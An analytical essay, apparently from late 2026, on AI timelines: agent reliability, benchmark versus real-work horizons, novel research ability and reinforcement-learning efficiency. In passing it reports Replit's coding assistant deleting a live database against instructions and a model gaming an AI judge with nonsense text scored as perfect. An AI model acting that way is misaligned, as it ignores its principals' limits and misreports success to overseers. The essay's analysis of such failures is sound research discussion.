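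The growth rate of the time horizon is much more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the dates in the table by about four months at the faster doubling time and eight at the slower one. The dates depend much more on whether the trend continues and whether it applies to ordinary work.

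### Reliability as a separate measure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that success rates leave out much of what people mean by reliability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft and nuclear plants:

- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
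- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get a misleadingly good average. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but the overall reliability score improved only slightly.

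This is weaker evidence for longer timelines than it sounds, because the score measures something quite different from nines. Accuracy can rise a long way while the score hardly changes. For each task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If a better model succeeds on half its attempts at the same task, it scores 0, and even at 90% it scores only 0.64. The score also penalises an agent for taking a different route to the right answer, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers.

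The result on predictability is more worrying. If an agent could predict which tasks it was likely to get wrong, it could hand them to a person, and its remaining work would be very reliable even without any gain in ability. Rabanser and colleagues name predictability and consistency as the areas that most need research. They presented the paper at a conference in the summer of 2026, so it doesn't cover that autumn's models.

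Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length more directly. They gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours, and collected more than 23,000 attempts. Agents got partial credit for completing part of a task. Their average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Tasks that take people longer are evidently not always much harder for agents.

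They also found that the strongest models were the most likely to stop acting coherently, for example by calling tools in no sensible order. This happened in up to 19% of attempts, apparently because these models tried more ambitious strategies. Adding a simple memory system helped none of the ten models on long tasks and made several worse. The study dates from April 2026, and the best open models are usually some months behind the leading ones, so newer agents may well do better.

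### Benchmarks and real work

The best evidence that reliability is further away than METR's trend implies comes from inside the labs. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its agents' performance on its own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

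In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares these data, and similar data from Google, with benchmark predictions. He calculates that, for the same models, benchmark scores imply 80% horizons about 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he calculates a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

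The 133-fold gap is probably too large, because Naam's 26.7 hours is converted from an index that combines many benchmarks, not measured by METR. If the 50% horizon was about a work week and the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon was the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would have been about seven hours, which is still about 36 times as long as 12 minutes.

Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that the agent can't do, however short they are. By the constant-rate formula, an agent that completes 46% of roughly three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes, but OpenAI's figure is 12 minutes. If one task in six were impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks permission or information, a 50% horizon of about 3.4 hours on the other tasks would produce both of OpenAI's figures. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument. If they are the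 explanation, better access to a company's files and people might help as much as a better model.

METR expected this kind of gap because it had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result rather than only what a program could check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

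A constant gap would delay reliable agents by only about a year and a half at the current rate of growth, or three years at the old one, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Slower growth would matter far more. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. This would be a very good reason to expect longer timelines if it continued for years, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and its staff may also have been giving agents harder work during that time.

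### How much reliability is enough

One reply to the compounding argument is that agents can check their work and try again. An agent that notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes cuts its error rate tenfold, adding one nine of reliability. Repeated attempts help even more when a test can identify the right answer, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has less than a 1% chance of failing three independent attempts.

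This is a good answer to *p*^*n*, which assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. It is less convincing against measured success rates, because METR's agents can already test and correct their work during each attempt. Repeated attempts at the same task are also far from independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would probably have solved few of them.

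People fail as well, but METR's method doesn't reflect this because it takes human times only from successful attempts. According to Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. So it is unfair to expect 99% success from an agent on tasks where skilled professionals fall well short of that. But these professionals were new to the projects, and an employee who gets stuck usually notices and asks someone. An agent that confidently hands over a wrong answer is more expensive to employ than such a person, even if it fails no more often.

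How many nines a job needs depends mainly on what a failure costs. If an agent saves *V* when it succeeds and costs *L* when it fails, it is worth using as long as

failure rate < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

An agent that saves $100 of work when it succeeds, and wastes $100 of somebody's time when it fails, is useful if it succeeds more than half the time. If a failure costs $100,000, the agent needs to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Such expensive failures are plausible. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

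Karpathy accepts that many jobs don't have this problem, including "vibe coding", in which people let a model write casual software without checking it closely. Companies already find agents good enough for some of their own software. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Nobody has measured how reliable those replacements are.

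AI research arguably tolerates errors better than many other uses of agents. A failed experiment wastes time and computing power, but it rarely hurts anyone, and researchers expect most ideas to fail anyway. The dangerous failures are mistakes nobody notices. Malo and colleagues describe how a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Still, AI that does most AI research could plausibly arrive earlier, and with several fewer nines of reliability, than AI that a hospital would leave unsupervised. The march of nines is therefore a stronger argument for late full automation than for a late SAR.

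### Measuring the nines directly

Much of this disagreement persists because nobody has measured high reliability well. An agent with a true success rate of 61% still has a 5% chance of passing all six of METR's runs of a task. A tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 for less than 0.1%. This is practical for short tasks, and a lab could collect such data from ordinary work.

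The most useful way to measure reliability would be to give agents the same set of real tasks every few months, exclude those that nobody could do, and count the failures that the agents did not flag themselves. If these failures fell tenfold in about a year, reliability would be a poor reason to expect a ten-year wait, except in jobs that need near-perfect reliability. If they levelled off while benchmark horizons kept doubling, Karpathy's comparison with self-driving would look much stronger. OpenAI's internal figures are the closest record of this kind so far, and we would learn more from another year of them than from any further analysis of METR's existing tasks.

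## Whether models can do work that has no precedent

Writing nanochat in the autumn of 2025 also lengthened Karpathy's timeline. The program has only about 8,000 lines, but he arranged it unusually. He told Patel that agents kept misreading it because they had memorized too much about how people normally write such code.

### What went wrong with nanochat

His main example was the way nanochat splits its training across eight graphics processors, or GPUs. Each GPU has its own copy of the model, reads its own share of the text and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. To keep the eight copies identical, every GPU has to update its weights using the average gradient:

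ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, includes a container called Distributed Data Parallel that does this averaging automatically. Karpathy didn't need it because he had written his own routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents couldn't adapt to this and kept pushing him to use the standard container.

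They also filled the code with error handling that nanochat didn't need, though a commercial product might, and they called outdated functions. Karpathy could have cleaned this up, but he decided the agents weren't worth the trouble. For most of the work he preferred autocomplete, where he typed the first few letters in the right place and the model finished the line.

Agents did help with two parts of the project. One was the routine, non-critical code that generates a report. The other was a faster version of the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. It was written in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to, but he already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood, so he could easily tell whether the new one worked. The agents therefore did better where the code was common and where someone could check it, but two examples are too few to show which mattered more.

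Patel asked why the models had such trouble, given that the techniques in nanochat had all appeared in published papers. Karpathy answered that the models knew the techniques but could not fit them into a program with its own style and assumptions. His experience with nanochat is therefore good evidence that the agents of 2025 were bad at adapting known ideas to unfamiliar code, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have new ideas.

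The nanochat case still matters for timelines because AI research requires code that nobody has written before. In the usual story of a rapid jump to superintelligence, as Patel put it, a million copies of a model look for small improvements to AI architectures. If agents are unusually bad at writing new code, that jump is further away, and Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". But nanochat is a teaching program that he wanted to be short and clean, and a lab that only wants to know whether an experiment works can put up with much uglier code.

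Karpathy thought pretraining gives models so much knowledge that they rely on it too heavily. He suggested that researchers look for ways to remove some of it while keeping the "cognitive core", his term for the general ability to solve problems.

### Karpathy's change of mind

Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that by March Karpathy had hardly typed a line of code since December.

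He still had plenty of complaints about the agents. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies, and they rarely argued with him when they should have. They might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he asked. He compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer and advised anyone with important code to watch them closely.

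These are much the same faults he had found while writing nanochat, where the agents wrongly assumed he needed the standard container and bloated his code. By early 2026, the agents were useful enough that he could put up with the faults.

His reversal is strong evidence against the pace he had predicted, since he had expected agents to take about a decade to become good enough and then saw a large part of the improvement in two months. It is weaker evidence about work without precedent, because he was describing programming in general, most of which has plenty of precedent.

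Anthropic's own code is more relevant here. Claude was writing most of it by May 2026, and an AI company's private code presumably includes a lot that is unlike anything online. But much of what Claude wrote was surely routine, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most complex coding tasks for inference software.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Developers who have worked on a project for years are in a similar position to Karpathy, because they know its conventions and a model has to work them out. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) summarises a trial METR ran in early 2025 to test how much AI helped such developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to save time. METR (2025) was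 concerned that people would conclude that AI tools were useless in general.

The result is now history, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results in February:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
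| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case METR assigned them to the group without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but AI only two. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to their reluctance. Some developers also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

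A single missing task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and a tenth that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI then reduces the total from 110 hours to about 88, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR would measure only the 4% saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis also lacks data on the tasks that nobody submitted.

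The trials didn't compare unusual code with ordinary code, so they aren't a direct test of whether precedent matters. But if agents had remained as confused by other people's conventions as they were by Karpathy's, the ten returning developers would probably still have been slower with AI. Their results suggest a real improvement, although the confidence interval includes no effect.

### Large scientific programs

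*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger and less familiar work. In the experiments it covers, scientists use light to switch nerve cells in fruit flies on or off and film the flies' behavior. Turning the film into results takes seven stages of software, some of which take an expert months to write. The stages average 447 lines of code, compared with 41 for the tasks in a similar earlier benchmark. The agents ran on models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

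The agents reliably solved several stages. Two of the hardest ones are a useful comparison:

- **Keypoint tracking** means locating 21 points on each fly's body to within a pixel or so. The agents had labelled examples and a clear measure of accuracy, but nobody told them which method to use. Most of them passed.
- **Body tracking** means following each fly through the film, even when flies overlap. Researchers have worked on this problem for a long time, so it has plenty of precedent. But the agents had no correct answers to compare with and had to decide for themselves whether their tracking was good enough. None of them ever passed.

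If lack of precedent were the main obstacle, body tracking should be relatively easy. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most when they have no set criterion and must use their own scientific judgement. The agents sometimes plotted their results to check them, as a scientist would, but mostly misread the plots or did nothing about what they saw. Another possible explanation is that the models were weak at visual reasoning, which body tracking also requires a great deal of.

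No agent completed all seven stages in a row, even with detailed instructions for each. Agents could solve some stages separately but failed them more often as part of the whole job, even though Horstmann and colleagues graded those stages independently of earlier mistakes. This looks more like the trouble agents have with long tasks than a problem with novelty. The study covers one research area and models that are now old, so somebody should repeat it with the models of late 2026.

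### Puzzles that no model has seen

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests novelty more directly. It consists of small video games without instructions. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The model has to work out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model uses with the number that people need on their first try. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level at least as efficiently as people do.

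People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts and found that models often identified the immediate effect of an action but failed to work out how the game worked overall. Some dropped a correct theory, and others kept a wrong one. At that point, the benchmark was strong evidence for Karpathy's view.

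By September, a model had almost completely solved it:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

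The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With its developer's own features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

The low scores in the spring and early summer were therefore partly due to a memory problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. But tripling Sol's score of 7.78% gives only about 23%, so most of the later improvement probably came from better models.

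Astra also learned the games quickly. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain faster learners even once models could solve the games. But Astra needed a lot of computing power. The full run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried.

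This largely refutes the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. It doesn't show that they can handle every new situation, because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. The hidden games were new to Astra, but their format was not, and a developer could have trained a model on many similar games since March. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the result "great and impressive". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

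Leading on new puzzles also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index, 164 to 167.

Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core gets some support from a result on the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles instead of games. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't store much knowledge of the world. But the winning entry on the private leaderboard scored 91%, so the small model's score doesn't come close to showing that less knowledge is better.

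### Mathematical discoveries

Any proof of an open problem is work that nobody has done before. Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei, about two years ago, why models that knew so much about so many fields had never combined that knowledge to discover anything. It was a good question then, but AI has since produced hundreds of important results in mathematics and computer science.

In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In the autumn, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

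People had chosen these problems and stated them precisely. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute published an exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. The ARC Prize team concluded from both proofs that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that formalising the problem is a large part of mathematical work. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and then much of algebra, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting things. Ord expects the same to happen with proof. In August 2026, he saw very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

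He argues that a perfect proving machine would still need somebody to tell it what to prove, because there are far too many possible statements. There are about 10^102 possible lines of 60 characters drawn from 50 symbols. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, a machine that settled a million of them every second would need more than 10^76 years. A quick way to judge which questions are interesting wouldn't help enough, since the machine would still have to look at each one. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

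Ord also tries to measure how much a question contributes. If a theorem takes 300 bits to state, the yes-or-no question it answers already contains 299 of them, because the answer adds only one. But this count doesn't measure the quality of a question, since a dull conjecture of the same length has just as many bits. It also leaves out the proof, which may take most of the effort.

His historical examples are more convincing. Someone could have explained curved space or fractals to Euclid in an afternoon with some drawings, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. The difficulty must have been in thinking of the ideas, since earlier mathematicians could have understood them.

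There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so developers have no obvious reward for training the skill. Models may have picked it up anyway during pretraining or while learning to prove theorems. Ord says there is little evidence either way, though he thinks AI could acquire these abilities very quickly. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is less cautious and assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics. He bases this on the speed of recent progress, which is a reasonable guide to how well AI will prove theorems but a poor guide to abilities that nobody has measured.

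### Whether AI research needs good questions

Patel accepts most of what Ord says about mathematics but thinks it matters much less for AI. He turns Ord's point around and says that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. A long list of settled conjectures is worth relatively little to mathematicians because they mainly want to understand things, whereas an AI lab mainly wants to train a better model and can use a method that works even if nobody knows why. Patel adds that deep learning hasn't needed much new theory in the past fifteen years.

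His example is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Other researchers had already seen that attention, a technique that lets a network draw on any part of a text directly, could speed up training and carry information over long passages. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks somebody could have combined these ideas two years earlier. Patel expects AI to be very good at finding such combinations because it is persistent and can use ideas from many neighbouring fields.

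This is a strong reply to Karpathy's worry about code that nobody has written before. AI research may be full of new code, but much of it has a clear test of success, such as a lower pretraining loss, and AI has become extremely good at new problems with clear tests. Even the Transformer example supports Ord a little, though. If the pieces were available two years earlier and a whole field of capable people failed to combine them, choosing what to try must have been hard. Testing ideas also costs more in AI than in mathematics, because a large training run can cost millions of dollars, so labs can't test every idea. In Anthropic's own test of research judgement, Claude did badly when the researcher had already chosen a strong next step.

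The argument has narrowed a great deal since October 2025, when Karpathy discussed an 8,000-line program written in an unusual style. It is still unclear whether AI can do well when nobody has defined success, and whether progress towards AGI depends on such work. Lasting memory is an example. If researchers can score it, for example by measuring how much a model improves over a month in the same job, it becomes the kind of problem that AI already solves. But Patel's reply doesn't cover lasting memory if it first needs a new way of thinking about learning, as Sutskever suspects it does.

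ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require a new idea rather than a known one. But a benchmark needs a way to grade answers, so it may test only the part of invention that is easiest to check. Mathematicians could also mix research questions proposed by AI with ones proposed by colleagues, rate them without knowing which is which, and check a few years later which ones led to useful research. This would be a fair test of a model, though the long wait makes it a poor training method.

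Researchers could get a faster answer by training a model only on text from before 2015, giving it the computing power of the time for experiments, and asking it to improve machine translation. If it invented something like the Transformer, Patel's case would be much stronger, because the model would have found one of the field's most important ideas without anyone telling it where to look. If it produced only small improvements to the networks of 2014, Douglas's claim would look more like hindsight, and the difficulty of choosing what to try would remain a good reason to expect slower progress.

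## How much a model learns from each reinforcement-learning attempt

AI became very good at problems with clear tests largely through reinforcement learning, but Karpathy argues that a model learns very little from each attempt. He told Patel in October 2025 that "reinforcement learning is terrible", though he added that everything before it was much worse. Harder tasks need longer and more expensive attempts, so this kind of training could become unaffordable before agents can do a whole job.

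### One score for the whole attempt

In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then reinforces everything in the successful attempts, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work gives the model only a single number to learn from.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a common formula for the weight of each attempt:

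weight = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

In Karpathy's example, the average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +5.7 and each wrong one gets −0.18. The same weight applies to the whole attempt, which can run to 128,000 tokens in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model.

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit for a result, and this method does it only by averaging over many attempts. If the model tries a useless substitution in 30% of its attempts, the substitution will be about as common in right attempts as in wrong ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. A harmful step will be rarer in right attempts, so training will gradually discourage it. The wrong turns therefore do disappear eventually, which Karpathy's description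 leaves out.

But three correct attempts are very few to average over. The useless substitution has a 2.7% chance of appearing in all three. If the model makes a thousand such harmless choices, about 27 will look essential by chance, and training will reinforce them.

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Every score is 0, so the average is 0 and so is the weight given to each attempt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that the model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds. A hundred failed attempts of 20,000 tokens each use two million tokens without changing the model, even if one attempt was a single step away from the answer.

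### How many bits a score carries

Information theory limits how much any learner could get from such scores. An outcome that had probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so surprising outcomes carry more. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and fails with probability 1 − *p*, which gives an average of

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At a success rate of 50%, this is exactly one bit. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, while each of the 99 failures carries about 0.014 bits because everyone expected it. The average is 0.08 bits. For attempts of 20,000 tokens, the limits are as follows:

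| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50 millionths |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 23 millionths |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 4 millionths |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 0.6 millionths |

In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), puts the limit on how much it can learn at about 16 bits per token at the start, when it cannot yet predict which of up to 100,000 possible tokens comes next. He estimates about 3 bits per token once the model can predict much of the text, which is 60,000 times the table's figure for a 50% success rate and about 750,000 times the figure for 1%.

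This comparison assumes that the score is a plain pass or fail and that the model can learn from nothing else in the attempt. An agent sees error messages and web pages as it works, but the standard method doesn't train it to predict them. Counting tokens makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is, because generating a token takes more computing time than reading one.

These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Ord checks his limit of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, whose weights he estimates could store about that much per token of training text. But by Patel's calculation, a version of Llama 3 could store only 0.07 bits per token, so it can't have kept more than about a fortieth of Ord's limit. Even compared with 0.07 bits, reinforcement learning at a 50% success rate is about 1,400 times less informative per token.

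### What Ord and Patel inferred

Ord thinks the gap grows as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 could use up to 16 million tokens on each task in METR's tests, and he guesses that it wrote about a million on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. At that rate, training would yield less than one bit per million tokens. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an agent trained on month-long projects would get one bit from each, which Newman called "a slow way to make progress".

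Newman's description is too pessimistic, because a lab can make many attempts at once and an agent usually works faster than a person. Ord also accepted that reinforcement learning had already produced very impressive results in mathematics and coding. He explained that it teaches a few things deeply, while pretraining teaches a great many things at once. A developer who pretrains a model to improve its coding also gets one that knows about Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction. By contrast, DeepMind once used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played Go far better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord therefore expected progress on the tasks that labs choose for training to be a weaker sign of a model's other abilities than it used to be.

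Patel made a related argument in a 2025 essay that focused on the success rate. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" and gives each of 100,000 tokens the same chance. In pretraining, the model learns that the answer is "blue", which provides 16.6 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, it learns only whether its guess was right, and it would guess wrong tens of thousands of times before happening to guess correctly. Each guess provides about 0.0002 bits on average.

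He added that models seem to need about as much computing power to go from a success rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model that learned only by reinforcement would spend most of its training in the range where it learns almost nothing from each attempt.

Patel inferred that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has. He also worried that it can't distinguish a careful, general method from a quick trick that happens to work on one problem. The model is much more likely to produce the trick, so training may reinforce it until the general method disappears. He thought this might explain why models could win coding competitions and still leave obvious bugs in ordinary software, and that fixing it would take a better training method rather than more of the same training. Nobody knows when someone will find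 such a method, which is a reason to expect longer timelines.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Both writers conceded that some bits are more valuable than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, whereas a score always concerns the task.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives this point much more weight. Its author had agreed with Ord and was puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working so well. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes brings strong gains within ten. The essay argues that reinforcement learning's few bits are nearly all signal, while pretraining's many bits are mostly noise for any one task. As evidence, it cites attempts to train models to imitate their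 own successful work token by token, which supplies far more bits but works less well.

The arithmetic supports the essay. If a model already uses the right method in 1% of its attempts, teaching it to always use that method takes only 6.6 bits of information, enough to pick out one possibility in a hundred. Even at 0.08 bits per attempt, a perfect learner could get this from about 80 attempts.

But suppose the right method comes up once in a billion attempts. Identifying it takes just 30 bits, but the model would need about a billion attempts to find it the first time. At 20,000 tokens each, that is 20 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. So a shortage of bits matters much less than whether the model ever succeeds. According to the essay, too, reinforcement learning could never teach a model English from scratch. Developers increasingly add a stage called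 mid-training, in which the model reads many examples of the work they want, so that it succeeds at least occasionally when reinforcement learning begins.

Developers can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time. Microsoft AI has its model make a few attempts at each problem, drops the problem if too many or too few succeed, and checks again after the full set of attempts. This wastes some computing power on the dropped problems, but much less than training on every problem would. For problems that a model never solves, *CoScale-RL* (2026) first trains the model on worked solutions, then switches to reinforcement learning once the model succeeds often enough. In games between two copies of a model, each copy automatically wins about half the time, and Patel thinks this is why self-play has been so productive.

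Choosing problems this way helps less with reliability. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits from another attempt at the same kind of task, and at 99.9% it gets 0.011. For each additional nine of reliability, the agent needs about ten times as many attempts to see the same number of failures. This is worse than the "march of nines" Karpathy described at Tesla, where each nine took about the same amount of work. Developers can instead train on harder tasks, where the agent still fails half the time, and hope that it also becomes more reliable on the easier ones.

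### Scoring more than the final result

The simplest way to help a model learn more from an attempt is to give partial credit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a computer can prove that a program is correct. The model at first averaged only 0.022 on new problems. With points for passing each stage of the checks, its average rose to 0.581 after 430 updates. But a model can earn partial credit without completing the task, and according to the paper, the higher score doesn't by itself establish that the model had become better at verification.

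Partial credit also can't close a gap this large. A score recorded with 32 bits of precision carries at most 32 bits of information, and Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Patel asked Karpathy why labs didn't score every step instead. Karpathy said it is easy to compare a final answer with the correct one, but hard to decide automatically how much credit a partial solution deserves. Many labs use another language model as the judge. The model in training then starts to produce strange text that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case he described, a model suddenly seemed to have solved all of its mathematics problems. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as perfect. Developers can train the judge to reject this, but endless other strings might also get high scores. Karpathy thought training against such a judge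 might work for 10 or 20 updates but not for 100 or 1,000.

Judging every step also takes computing power, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) points out. Microsoft AI uses AI judges for some of its rewards but still gives each attempt one overall score.

A more successful approach uses a better model as a teacher. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the smaller model makes its own attempts, and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model trained this way reached 70% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

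A tenfold saving is very useful, but it is far smaller than the increase in the number of graded tokens. One reason is that most grades provide very little information. Ko, Abdali and colleagues find in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that most tokens get almost no credit or blame, while a few very bad grades can dominate training and suppress good lines of reasoning.

Distillation also needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it doesn't explain how the world's best model would improve. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends having a strong model discover better behaviour from sparse scores and then teach it to smaller models. A model can also learn from a copy of itself that has been given the correct solution, but only where somebody already has that solution.

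Labs can avoid repeating some of the learning from sparse scores when they train a new model. Microsoft AI found that about a million reasoning traces from one model were enough to bring a fresh model up to the same level. It used this method both to recover from training runs that had collapsed and to carry progress over to newer pretrained models.

### How gains grow with computing power

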